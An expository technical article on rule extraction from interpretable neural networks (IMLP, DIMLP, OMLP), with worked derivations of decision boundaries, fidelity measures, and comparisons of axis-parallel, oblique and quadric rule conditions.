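# Oblique, quadric and modular rule extraction from interpretable neural networks

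## How a network yields axis-parallel rules

Rule extraction rewrites a trained model's decisions as statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then this class". It is usually applied to neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums and output a class without an explanation. The field is older than the current interest in explainable AI. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method to 1988. Much of the motivation came from medicine, where a physician has little reason to accept a network's diagnosis without an explanation.

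Some extraction methods work on any trained network. Others, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues class as constrained, require a special architecture or training method. Guido Bologna built such architectures at the University of Geneva in the 1990s. His doctoral thesis, Bologna (1998), *Conventional symbolic rule extraction from multi layer perceptrons*, starts from the Interpretable Multi-Layer Perceptron (IMLP), whose rules test one input at a time, and applies its key ideas to four more designs. The Discretized IMLP (DIMLP) gives rules of the same kind from a more compact network. The Oblique Multi-Layer Perceptron (OMLP) gives rules on weighted sums of inputs, and the High Order OMLP (HOOMLP) gives rules whose boundaries are paraboloids, ellipsoids or spheres. Modular Transparent Boxes (MTB) combine several interpretable sub-models and give rules for each sub-model and for the combination.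 The name OMLP had already appeared in Bologna and Pellegrini (1997), *Accurate decomposition of standard MLP classification responses into symbolic rules*, alongside the IMLP and the standard network.

### Rules and their measures

The rule "if blood pressure is above 140 and age is above 60, then high risk" has two conditions, called antecedents in the older literature. Both are axis-parallel, meaning that each compares a single input with a threshold. On a chart with blood pressure on one axis and age on the other, the boundary of each condition is a line parallel to one of the axes, and several such lines together bound a rectangle. With more than two inputs, the rectangle becomes a box with one dimension per input, open on any side where the rule sets no condition.

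A set of rules can be ordered or unordered. An ordered set has the form "if A then high risk, else if B then low risk, else ...", so the second rule applies only when the first does not, and it implicitly includes the condition "not A". The tenth rule includes nine such negations. In an unordered set, every rule states all its conditions. Bologna and Hayashi (2017), in *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks*, note that a reader can then examine each rule in isolation, though the set usually has more rules and longer ones.

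With unordered rules, a new case may satisfy no rule, or several rules that name different classes. An ordered list with a final "else" avoids both problems. Bologna and Hayashi (2018), in *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, use the network's output to resolve them. If no rule applies, the case keeps the network's class but has no explanation. If rules for different classes apply, the ones that agree with the network serve as the explanation and the others are ignored. If none of them agrees, the rules have misclassified the case.

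Researchers often judge extracted rules by four measures. Accuracy is the share of cases on which the rules give the true class. Fidelity is the share on which they give the same class as the network, so if rules and network agree on 190 cases out of 200, fidelity is 95%. Rules that perfectly copy a bad network have 100% fidelity but poor accuracy. Coverage, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues call completeness, is the share of cases to which at least one rule applies. Comprehensibility is harder to define. Most authors count the rules and the conditions per rule. According to Bologna and Hayashi, Alex Freitas objects that a set with few rules is not necessarily easy to understand, and he prefers a measure that depends mainly on how many conditions a reader meets per prediction.

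### The boundary of an ordinary network

The standard feedforward network is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each of its units forms a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias:

a = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

and passes the sum through an S-shaped function, the sigmoid σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at a = 0. Units in a hidden layer feed units in the next layer, and the last layer gives the output. With two classes and one output unit, the network chooses the first class when the output exceeds 0.5, that is, when the sum entering the output unit exceeds zero. The boundary between the classes is the set of inputs for which that sum is exactly zero.

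Bologna states in the thesis that the equation of this boundary has one linear and one logarithmic term. The derivation is short. Take a single hidden unit with output σ(a), and let the output unit have bias v₀ and weight v₁. On the boundary

v₀ + v₁σ(a) = 0, so σ(a) = −v₀/v₁.

The inverse of the sigmoid turns a value p back into the sum ln(p/(1 − p)). Applying it to both sides gives

(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) − ln(−v₀/(v₀ + v₁)) = 0.

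The bracketed term is linear in the inputs and the logarithm is constant, so the boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface on which a weighted sum of inputs has a fixed value. The boundary exists only if −v₀/v₁ lies between 0 and 1. With v₀ = −2 and v₁ = 3, the logarithm is ln 2, so the boundary lies where the hidden unit's sum is about 0.69. With v₀ = −2 and v₁ = 1, the equation would need σ(a) = 2, which is outside the sigmoid's range, so the network assigns every input to the same class.

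A second hidden unit spoils the flatness. Write h₂ for its output and v₂ for its weight into the output unit. The same steps, solved for the first unit's sum a₁, lead to

a₁ − ln(−(v₀ + v₂h₂)/(v₀ + v₁ + v₂h₂)) = 0.

The form is unchanged, but h₂ is a sigmoid of the inputs, so the logarithm varies with the inputs and the boundary bends. Let v₀ = −3 and v₁ = v₂ = 2. The logarithmic term becomes ln((3 − 2h₂)/(2h₂ − 1)). Where h₂ is practically 1, the term is practically 0 and the boundary follows the plane on which the first unit's sum is zero. The term rises to 1.10 at h₂ = 0.75 and 2.20 at h₂ = 0.6, which moves the boundary away from that plane. The boundary therefore has two nearly flat stretches, one for each unit, joined by a rounded corner.

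So the boundary is flat if the logarithmic term is constant. The converse also holds, except in two cases. If v₀ = 0 and v₂ = −v₁, the logarithm equals the second unit's weighted sum, and if v₀ = −v₁ and v₂ = v₁, it equals minus that sum. In both cases the boundary is flat although the term varies. Training will almost never produce either combination exactly. With more hidden units, the contributions of all the others replace v₂h₂, and the boundary can bend in more ways. This is why *Accurate decomposition of standard MLP classification responses into symbolic rules* (1997) could easily determine the hyperplanes of the OMLP and the IMLP but offered only a sufficient condition for detecting possible hyperplanes in a standard MLP.

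Curved and tilted boundaries are both obstacles to simple rules. Even where an MLP's boundary is flat, its equation contains every input that feeds the unit, so the plane generally runs at an angle to the axes. Such planes enclose polyhedra, which a rule made of single-input tests generally can't match exactly because it describes a box with sides parallel to the axes.

### The IMLP

The IMLP removes both obstacles by changing only the first hidden layer. Each unit in that layer receives a single input and a bias, which removes the tilt. Each is also a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if w₀ + w₁x is greater than zero and 0 otherwise, and this removes the smoothly varying logarithm. The layers above keep their sigmoids and full connections.

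A threshold unit switches at x = −w₀/w₁. With weight 1 and bias −140 on blood pressure, it switches at 140. The later weights determine whether the class changes at that point, as an example in Bologna and Hayashi's 2017 paper shows. Suppose the output bias v₀ is −2 and the unit's weight to the output is v₁. The output sum is then −2 below the switch, where the unit contributes nothing, and −2 + v₁ above it. If v₁ = 1, the sum rises to −1, which is still negative, so the class stays the same and there is no real boundary. If v₁ = 3, the sum rises to 1 and the class changes, so the boundary is real. When the output bias is negative, the boundary is real if v₁ > |v₀|.

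The same test applied to the smooth network with one hidden unit, but there the later weights also moved the boundary, by 0.69 in the example above. In the IMLP, the later weights determine only whether the boundary exists, and its position depends on w₀ and w₁ alone. One can therefore list every place where a boundary could lie before looking at the rest of the network.

Bologna and Hayashi give an example in which two threshold units receive the same input. The output bias is −1, the weights are 2 and −3, and the unit with weight 2 switches first. As the input rises, the output sum goes from −1 to 1 and then to −2, so the first class occupies the band between the two thresholds, with a real boundary on either side.

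With two inputs the units cut the plane into rectangles. Return to blood pressure and age, with thresholds at 140 and 60, and to the output weights of the smooth example (bias −3, both weights 2). Every patient now produces an activation pattern, the list of zeros and ones from the first layer, and there are only four such patterns:

| Pressure above 140 | Age above 60 | Output sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
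| 0 | 0 | −3 | low risk |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | low risk |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | low risk |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | high risk |

The rounded corner is now a right angle. The table also describes everything the network can do, because the second layer receives identical lists of zeros and ones for any two patients with the same pattern and must give them the same class. Rules that reproduce the table therefore reproduce the network, which is the basis for the thesis's claim of 100% fidelity.

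Copying the table line by line would give four rules of two conditions each. Boolean minimisation shortens them. It is a standard technique of circuit design that looks for the smallest logical expression with a given table of inputs and outputs. Here the three low-risk lines reduce to "pressure not above 140, or age not above 60", and the rule set becomes:

- if pressure is at most 140, then low risk;
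- if age is at most 60, then low risk;
- if pressure is above 140 and age is above 60, then high risk.

A 50-year-old with a pressure of 120 satisfies both low-risk rules, but this overlap is harmless. Bologna and Hayashi use an example with the same structure in their 2018 comparison.

The minimiser can also use impossible patterns to shorten the rules. Suppose one unit tests whether blood pressure is above 140, another tests whether it is above 160, and the first class is the band between these thresholds. No patient can be above 160 without being above 140, so the minimiser may assign that pattern to whichever class makes the expression shorter. The rules for the other class are then "at most 140" and "above 160", each with one condition where a literal copy of the patterns would have two.

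The table can become very large. K threshold units give up to 2 to the power K patterns, and ten inputs with three thresholds each still leave more than a million boxes. An extractor that uses only the patterns found in the training data needs at most one line per training case, but its guarantee covers only those cases. Bologna says that rules with 100% fidelity can be extracted from the IMLP in polynomial time "in practice", meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is notable because extracting rules from general MLPs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from the DIMLP Neural Network* (Bologna, 2000) cites Espresso-MV, a 1985 program for minimising logical expressions whose variables may take more than two values.

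One hidden layer is sometimes not enough. Suppose high risk should hold when exactly one of the two conditions is true, which is the exclusive or (XOR) problem. The output weights would have to satisfy v₀ + v₁ > 0 and v₀ + v₂ > 0, and also v₀ ≤ 0 and v₀ + v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0. Adding the first pair gives 2v₀ + v₁ + v₂ > 0, and adding the second pair gives 2v₀ + v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0, so no such weights exist. A second hidden layer solves the problem by giving the network more freedom in assigning boxes to classes. The cuts stay where they were because the first layer alone fixes their positions. According to the thesis, the IMLP is a universal approximator despite its reduced expressive power, though approximating a tilted boundary may take many boxes.

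A designer can also use the correspondence between conditions and units in reverse, to write a known rule into the network. In the scheme Bologna and Hayashi describe, the condition "x is at least t" becomes a unit with weight 1 and bias −t. For a rule with r conditions, the output unit has a weight of 100 for each condition's unit and a bias of −100r + 10. Its sum is 10 if all conditions hold and −90 or less if any fails.

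Training is the weak point of the IMLP, because the usual method, backpropagation, does not work on threshold units. Backpropagation computes the gradient, meaning how the error would change with a small change in each weight, and then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A threshold unit's output is flat everywhere except at the switch, where it jumps, so its slope is either zero or undefined. Bologna therefore trained the IMLP by simulated annealing, which makes a random change to the weights and keeps it if the error falls. If the error rises by E, the change is kept with probability exp(−E/T). The "temperature" T starts high and shrinks, so that the search can climb out of poor solutions early on and settle later. Simulated annealing needs no gradient, but it is slow. For networks with a single hidden layer, Bologna and Hayashi suggest a faster method borrowed from the Extreme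 Learning Machine, which fixes the first-layer weights at random and computes the output weights in one algebraic step.

In *Three medical examples in neural network rule extraction*, an early study, Bologna and Pellegrini (1997) tested a perceptron whose architecture allows explanation by rules. Its mean accuracy was 96.3% on breast cancer, 90.0% on coronary heart disease and 99.3% on thyroid disorders, slightly better than C4.5, a widely used program that learns decision trees directly from data. Bologna tested the IMLP more widely in the thesis and concluded that it predicted better than both the standard MLP and C4.5 in half of the classification problems. That is a respectable result for a network with such restricted boundaries, though in the other half at least one of the other two methods did as well or better.

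Bologna reports that the IMLP tends to produce less comprehensible rules than C4.5. Using an approximate covering in the minimisation step, which does not have to reproduce every line of the table, made the rules easier to understand but slightly less accurate. On this evidence, there was little reason to prefer the IMLP to a decision tree if the only aim was a short list of readable rules.

*Accurate decomposition of standard MLP classification responses into symbolic rules* pairs a standard MLP with an IMLP. The MLP classifies each case, and the IMLP, trained on the MLP's answers, supplies the rules that justify them. If the two disagree on a new case, the IMLP is retrained with that case added until they agree. The MLP keeps its accuracy, but the justification comes from a different model, which has matched the MLP only on the cases processed so far.

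### The DIMLP

Two costs of the IMLP led to the DIMLP. One is the slow training, and the other is that every possible cut needs a unit of its own. The DIMLP keeps the rule that a first-layer unit sees one input, but it replaces the single jump with a staircase of q steps that follows the sigmoid. With a for the unit's weighted sum, σ for the sigmoid and square brackets for "integer part of", the staircase S is

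S(a) = σ(Rmin) if a ≤ Rmin,

S(a) = σ(Rmax) if a ≥ Rmax,

S(a) = σ(Rmin + [q(a − Rmin)/(Rmax − Rmin)] · (Rmax − Rmin)/q) in between.

Bologna and Hayashi's 2017 paper misprints Rmax as Rmin in the second condition; their 2018 paper has it right. The unit rounds its sum down to the nearest point on a grid and takes the sigmoid of the result. By default, the range is −5 to 5 and q = 50, so each step is 0.2 wide. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so the staircase differs from the sigmoid by at most 0.05.

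Every jump is a place where the class might change, so each unit supplies q possible boundaries. Bologna and Hayashi call them virtual hyperplanes and call the ones at which the class really does change effective. For a unit with weight w and bias w₀ they lie at

x = (Rmin − w₀ + k(Rmax − Rmin)/q)/w, for k = 1 to q.

A unit on blood pressure with weight 0.04 and bias −5.2 has jumps at 10, 15, 20 and so on up to 255, so the rules can use a cut at 140 but not one at 143. This one staircase unit offers as many cuts as fifty IMLP units on the same input, but with less freedom, because the sizes of its jumps follow the sigmoid instead of each having a separate weight. In practice, a DIMLP often has only one first-layer unit per input, followed by a second hidden layer. With q = 1, a DIMLP is the same as an IMLP, up to a shift of the bias and a rescaling of the later weights.

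The staircase is flat between jumps, so its true gradient is as useless for training as a threshold unit's. But because the staircase is so close to the sigmoid, the program can compute the gradient as if every unit were a smooth sigmoid and train by ordinary backpropagation, minimising half the sum of squared differences between outputs and targets. To decide when to stop, it uses the error of the staircase network, which will later do the classifying. This works with fifty steps because the two versions nearly coincide, whereas with one wide step they would differ too much. Bologna and Hayashi left the other settings at fixed defaults: a learning rate of 0.1, a momentum of 0.6, and a constant of 0.01 for "flat spot elimination", which keeps learning from stalling in units whose sigmoid has levelled off.

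The extraction algorithm must then determine which virtual hyperplanes are effective and describe the resulting boxes briefly. It has five steps.

1. Rank the hyperplanes. The relevance of a hyperplane is the number of training examples for which it marks the transition to a different class, according to the network's own answers.
2. Build a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in classes. Each branching point takes the hyperplane with the highest relevance in the region that the tests so far have marked off.
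3. Read every path from the top of the tree to an end as a rule, and prune the rules. At each turn, delete the condition whose removal lets its rule cover the most additional examples without contradicting the network.
4. Delete rules that have become unnecessary.
5. Move the thresholds that remain. Each may shift to another hyperplane of the same input, and the algorithm picks the shift that adds the most examples, again without contradicting the network.

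Suppose that a DIMLP gives "high risk" to exactly those training patients with a pressure of at least 140 and an age of at least 60, and that the cut at 140 ranks highest. The tree tests pressure first. Everyone below 140 is low risk and that branch ends; on the other branch it tests age. Three rules result:

- pressure below 140, low risk;
- pressure at least 140 and age below 60, low risk;
- pressure at least 140 and age at least 60, high risk.

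The rules are disjoint at this stage, so each patient satisfies exactly one. Pruning then removes the pressure condition from the second rule, because all patients under 60 are low risk whatever their pressure, and the shorter rule covers more of them. The high-risk rule keeps all its conditions, because removing any of them would make it cover patients the network classifies as low risk. The final rule set is the same as the one Boolean minimisation gave for the IMLP, but it was obtained without a table of patterns.

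The fifth step can also move thresholds. If the only training patients with a pressure between 140 and 150 are two 45-year-olds, the threshold in the first rule can move up to 150 to cover them both, since no training patient contradicts it. But a new 70-year-old patient with a pressure of 145 would then satisfy one rule for low risk and another for high risk. The algorithm guarantees 100% fidelity only on the training set. Bologna and Hayashi extracted rule sets from networks and from other models in DIMLP form, and report average fidelities from 88.3% to 100% on held-out cases for the most accurate rule sets on 25 datasets.

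The tree in the second step resembles one that C4.5 would build, but C4.5 chooses its cuts by how well they separate the labels in the data. Here the network has already fixed the possible cuts and the class of every example, and the tree only organises what the network has learned. Training the network first is worthwhile if it predicts better than a direct rule learner. Bologna and Hayashi defend the extra computing time on the same grounds, since no kind of model is best on every problem. The early results moderately support this argument. Bologna reports better average accuracy than C4.5 on the three public problems in the DIMLP chapter. In *Rule extraction from a multilayer perceptron with staircase activation functions*, Bologna (2000) found that the DIMLP outperformed both standard perceptrons and C4.5 on some of five public datasets.

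*Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) reports that the algorithm's computation grows with the fourth power of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs can multiply the work by sixteen, and gives this as the reason the algorithm did not suit deep networks in practice. The 2025 work still uses the DIMLP, but mainly to fix where boundaries can lie in ensembles (which are themselves DIMLPs with one more layer), in support vector machines, and in convolutional networks for images, where a frozen layer just after the input does the rounding. To extract rules, *Fidex and FidexGlo* replaces the tree with a greedy search that builds a rule for one case at a time, adding at each step the hyperplane that raises fidelity most.

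## Choosing the shape of the conditions

Bologna calls the IMLP a universal approximator, meaning that with enough units it can approximate any class boundary of practical interest as closely as desired. Many readable models share this property. *Newron* (2021) proves it for three kinds of neuron designed for interpretability, and Marton (2026) points out in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that decision trees have it too, though a tree may have to grow very large, especially to approximate a smooth function. Boxes can therefore approximate whatever tilted or curved conditions can represent, so the shape of the conditions matters more for how many rules are needed and how hard each rule is to understand.

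### Tilted and round regions

Suppose that two inputs each range from 0 to 1, that the cases lie evenly over this unit square, and that the first class is the region where x₁ + x₂ is below 1. One oblique condition describes it exactly. To describe it with boxes, cut the square into k vertical strips of equal width and end the box in each strip at the height where the true boundary crosses the middle of the strip. Each box then misses a small triangle on its left and wrongly includes another on its right. Both triangles have two sides of length 1/(2k), so each has an area of 1/(8k²), and the k strips together give

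error = 2k · 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

Four boxes misclassify 6.25% of the cases, and it takes 25 boxes to reach 1%. Moving the cuts to their best positions lowers the error only to 1/(4k + 2), which still means 25 boxes for 1%. The rules would begin like this:

- if x₁ is below 0.04 and x₂ is below 0.98, then first class;
- if x₁ is below 0.08 and x₂ is below 0.94, then first class.

There are 23 more. A reader would have to notice that the two thresholds always add up to 1.02 to discover that the class depends on a sum. The problem gets worse with more inputs. With three inputs, the strips become columns on a k-by-k grid, but the error still shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many boxes.

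Round regions are difficult for both flat shapes. The disc of radius 1 has an area of π, about 3.14. The largest box that stays within it is a square with an area of 2, which misses 36% of the disc. Eight oblique conditions can form a regular octagon around the disc, with an area of 8 tan(π/8), or about 3.31, which overshoots by 5.5%. All eight fit into one rule, because a case lies inside the octagon when it satisfies all of them, but a regular polygon needs 19 sides to bring the overshoot below 1%. The single quadric condition x₁² + x₂² < 1 describes the disc exactly. With ten inputs the disc becomes a ten-dimensional ball, and the largest box inside it fills only 0.4% of its volume.

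These comparisons assume that the learner finds the exact condition, which can be hard. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, count the ways one test can divide n cases with d inputs. There are n·d axis-parallel divisions, while the number of oblique divisions can be up to 2ᵈ times the number of ways to pick d cases out of n. For 100 cases and ten inputs, that is 1,000 against about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. A tree program can try every axis-parallel division, but it has to search for a good oblique one by trial and improvement.

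Murthy and colleagues tested their own program, OC1, on 2,000 artificial cases with ten inputs and two classes that a single plane could separate. Without random restarts, OC1's trees averaged 67 leaves, where two would have been enough, and 89.8% accuracy. With twenty restarts, and up to twenty random jumps whenever the search stalled, they averaged 14 leaves and 97.2% accuracy. Another program, which trains a linear classifier at each node, almost always found the plane, but it did much worse than OC1 on two other artificial problems that no single plane could solve.

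### A box described with tilted planes

In the reverse case, the true boundary in the unit square is x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ is irrelevant. An axis-parallel condition needs only one threshold, but an oblique learner has to give x₂ a weight of exactly zero. It rarely will, because many slightly tilted lines separate a finite set of training cases equally well. If it chooses x₁ + 0.1x₂ < 0.55, the line crosses the true boundary at its midpoint and is off by 0.05 at either end, which misclassifies 2.5% of the cases. With nine irrelevant inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, the error is about 7%.

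A box bounded on every input has two sides per input, so with ten inputs an axis-parallel rule for it contains 20 thresholds. The oblique version contains 20 conditions with 11 constants each, or 220 numbers, of which 180 should be zero. More data or a penalty on large weights would reduce the tilt of the oblique conditions, but at best the result would be the axis-parallel rule. Ellipsoids fit a box even worse, since an ellipse drawn inside a rectangle misses at least 21% of its area.

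### Constants and overfitting

The richer shapes differ greatly in how many numbers the learner must estimate for one condition:

| Shape of the condition | Constants for d inputs | d = 10 | d = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-parallel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oblique | d + 1 | 11 | 61 |
| Sphere | d + 1 | 11 | 61 |
| Axis-aligned ellipsoid | 2d | 20 | 120 |
| General quadric | (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 | 66 | 1,891 |

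A sphere has a centre and a radius, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid has a centre and one width per input. The general quadric also has a term for every product of two inputs, which lets an ellipsoid tilt. With ten inputs, it has coefficients for 10 squares, 45 products, the 10 inputs themselves and a constant. (Multiplying an oblique or quadric condition by a positive number leaves it unchanged, so one coefficient in each is redundant.) For polynomials of degree D in d inputs, *Epsilon-approximations and epsilon-nets* (2017) counts (D + d)!/(D! d!) coefficients. Cubic conditions would therefore need 286 coefficients for ten inputs and 39,711 for sixty.

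So many constants create a risk of overfitting, which means fitting accidental patterns in the training data that do not hold for new cases. A quadric condition is linear in its coefficients, so requiring it to equal 1 for every case of the first class and −1 for every other case gives one linear equation per training case. With 60 inputs and 200 cases, there are 200 equations for 1,891 unknowns, so a solution almost always exists, even if the classes were assigned at random. Perfect training accuracy is then no evidence that the boundary is curved. An oblique condition on the same inputs can fit arbitrary classes for only about 61 cases.

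The standard measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that conditions of a given shape can divide in every possible way for at least one arrangement of the points. A straight line can separate any subset of three points from the rest unless the points lie on one line, but no arrangement of four points allows this, so the VC dimension of oblique conditions on two inputs is 3. On d inputs it is d + 1. Do, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) confirm in *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* that it is also d + 1 for balls, or d + 2 if the first class may lie either inside or outside the ball. Akama and Irie (2011) proved in *VC dimension of ellipsoids* that it is exactly (d² + 3d)/2 for ellipsoids, which is 65 for ten inputs and 1,890 for sixty. This formula gives the number of coefficients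 in the table minus the redundant one.

A classical bound, which *Exact Recovery of Mangled Clusters with Same-Cluster Queries* (2020) restates, connects the VC dimension V to the amount of data. If the true region has the assumed shape, then

m ≥ c · (V ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε

training cases are enough to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, where c is a fixed constant. For a given error, the number of cases grows roughly in proportion to V. By this bound, going from a plane to an ellipsoid takes about six times as much data with ten inputs and about thirty times as much with sixty.

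The bound covers the worst case, and real data are often easier. Inputs such as height, weight and waist size rise and fall together, so the cases may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. For such data, if well behaved, Do and colleagues show that the difficulty can depend on the lower dimension alone. They also show that the number of constants is only a rough guide to the VC dimension. Diamond-shaped regions, in which the sum of the absolute distances from a centre stays below a limit, have d + 1 constants, like spheres, but a VC dimension of at least about 5d/3.

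Comparing only single conditions is also unfair, because a simpler shape may need many more of them. In the triangle example, 25 boxes need 49 thresholds to approximate what three constants describe exactly. On real data, however, an oblique tree can contain more numbers than an axis-parallel one. When Murthy and colleagues classified faint stars and galaxies from 14 measurements, OC1's trees had 13 end points on average, against 29 when it was restricted to axis-parallel tests. A tree with 13 end points has 12 tests, each with up to 15 constants, so it may contain 180 numbers, while the larger tree contains 28. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that an oblique tree with fewer end points may still contain more information.

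### A procedure for choosing

It is best to consider the inputs before fitting anything. A weighted sum is useful in a rule if a specialist could name it, as with total income minus total debt. A sum of age and cholesterol with weights of 0.37 and −1.2 probably has no name. A distance from a centre makes sense when there is a typical profile and departures from it matter in every direction. These spherical conditions also need inputs on comparable scales, because changing one input from metres to centimetres turns a sphere into a long ellipsoid.

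Sometimes a derived input removes the need for a more complex shape. Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and doctors commonly define obesity as an index of 30 or more. This condition is quadric in weight and height (weight − 30 · height² ≥ 0), oblique in their logarithms, and axis-parallel if the index itself is an input. Where specialists already use such a quantity, adding it to the data is usually better than making the network learn it.

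The next step is to fit a simple model of each shape and compare them on held-out cases. A small decision tree is enough for boxes. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a sigmoid, can fit a single oblique condition. It can also fit spherical boundaries if the sum of the squared inputs is added as an extra input, axis-aligned ellipsoids if each square is added separately, and general quadrics if the products of the inputs are added as well. Logistic regression fits only one boundary, though, so an oblique tree such as OC1 is a better test if the region may have several tilted sides. If there is already a trained network to explain, its predictions can replace the true classes, and the comparison then measures fidelity instead of accuracy.

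Small differences in these comparisons can easily arise by chance. Suppose that, out of 200 held-out cases, the quadric model alone is right on 12 and the axis-parallel model alone is right on 8, so the quadric model leads by four cases, or two percentage points. If two equally good models disagree on 20 cases, chance alone typically produces a lead of about √20, or 4.5 cases, so a lead of four doesn't show that the quadric model is better.

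When two shapes perform equally well, the plainer one should be preferred. Such ties are common. On the iris data, which describe 150 flowers by four measurements, Murthy and colleagues found 94.7% accuracy for OC1 and 95.1% for C4.5, with standard deviations of about three points and trees of similar size. Holte pointed out in 1993 that on four of five datasets in an earlier study, rules with at most two inputs had outperformed more complex ones. According to Marton, axis-parallel tests also suit the irregular patterns typical of tabular data. However, *HHCART* (2015) cites many studies in which oblique trees were generally smaller and more accurate, so the plain shape is a starting point, to be replaced if another shape does better on held-out data.

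Ease of reading also favours the plainer shape, although the direct evidence is thin. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) gave people problems to solve with decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules. Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, consider oblique trees hard to interpret on most datasets because each cut involves so many inputs. A cut on only two inputs avoids much of this difficulty because it can be plotted, and it has three constants however many inputs the data contain.

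A learning program can apply the same preference for simpler tests at every step. OC1 first finds the best axis-parallel test and replaces it only if an oblique one separates the classes better, and the user can require a larger improvement. By default, it doesn't try oblique tests where fewer than twice as many cases as inputs remain. At two cases per free constant, a general quadric in ten inputs, which has 65 free constants, would require about 130 cases. Upadhya and Cohen add a fixed penalty to every test on two inputs, so their program chooses one only when it clearly reduces the error. *Geometric Decision Tree* (2010) describes omnivariate trees, which choose between axis-parallel, oblique and curved tests at each branching point.

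The preference for plain shapes has one exception. On a few hundred cases, the 25 boxes of the triangle example would probably tie in accuracy with the single oblique condition, because an error of 1% is too small to detect. If the weighted sum has a meaning in the domain, one rule with three constants is easier to understand than 25 rules with 49 thresholds. How often this happens with real data has to be measured on trained networks.

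## Building a network whose rules use weighted sums of inputs

An IMLP needs many boxes to approximate a tilted boundary because each of its first-layer units sees only one input. The Oblique Multi-Layer Perceptron (OMLP) removes this restriction. Bologna describes it as the design whose internal representation is most similar to a standard MLP's, and its rules contain weighted sums of inputs. *Accurate decomposition of standard MLP classification responses into symbolic rules* reports that its hyperplane equations are as easy to determine as those of the IMLP. A network fits this description if every unit in its first hidden layer receives all the inputs, as in a standard MLP, and outputs only 0 or 1, as in an IMLP. This is a reconstruction from the OMLP's published properties, and the details of Bologna's own design may differ.

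### From threshold units to oblique rules

The weights of a unit in this layer give the equation of the plane where the unit switches, w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = 0. As in the IMLP, the later layers only determine where on this plane the class changes.

Suppose that two inputs each range from 0 to 2 and that the first layer has three units:

- h₁ outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1;
- h₂ outputs 1 if x₁ > x₂;
- h₃ outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 2.

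The output unit has a bias of −3 and a weight of 2 for each of them, so the network chooses the first class when at least two units output 1. Three units have eight activation patterns on paper, but only six can occur:

| h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | second |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | second |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | second |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | first |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | first |
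| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | first |

The patterns 001 and 011 are missing because a sum above 2 is also above 1. If the minimiser may assign them freely, as in the IMLP, it arrives at four rules:

- if x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂, then first class;
- if x₁ + x₂ > 2, then first class;
- if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, then second class;
- if x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, then second class.

These rules contain six conditions. A minimiser that treated all eight patterns as possible would need a rule for every pair of units, or three rules per class and twelve conditions in total. The longer set would be equally faithful to the network, but it would include rules such as "if x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ + x₂ > 2", where one condition is redundant.

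The boundary between the classes has two corners. It follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 where x₁ is larger than x₂, turns onto the line x₁ = x₂, and then turns onto the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. Each line separates the classes along only one stretch.

Alexander and Mozer, who extracted rules from conventional networks one unit at a time, used a different form of rule, the n-of-m expression. It is true when at least n of its m conditions hold, so "at least 2 of these 3" describes the output unit in one line. Expressing "at least 5 of these 10" with ordinary rules takes 252 of them, each with five conditions, if the ten conditions are independent. An n-of-m expression works best when the output weights are roughly equal, and it doesn't show that one condition implies another.

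### Which patterns can occur

In the example, the impossible patterns are easy to see because h₁ and h₃ test the same sum. Impossible patterns are always easy to find when the conditions are axis-parallel, because only thresholds on the same input can conflict, so checking them in pairs is enough.

A set of oblique conditions can be contradictory even if every pair in it is compatible. For example, any two of the conditions x₁ > 0.6, x₂ > 0.6 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 can hold together, but all three can't, because the first two push the sum above 1.2. By Helly's theorem, a conflict among conditions on d inputs can involve as many as d + 1 of them, so with ten inputs, a contradiction may appear only when eleven conditions are combined.

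Linear programming can settle each case. It finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the variables must satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and standard software solves such problems quickly. For a given pattern, let sᵢ be 1 if unit i outputs 1 and −1 if it outputs 0, and let aᵢ(x) be the unit's weighted sum for the input x. The program then looks for the x and t that

maximise t, subject to sᵢ · aᵢ(x) ≥ t for every unit i, and t ≤ 1.

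If the largest t is positive, the pattern can occur, and x is a case that produces it. If the largest t is zero or negative, no case produces the pattern, except possibly cases that lie exactly on a plane. The limit t ≤ 1 is there only to keep the answer finite when the region extends to infinity.

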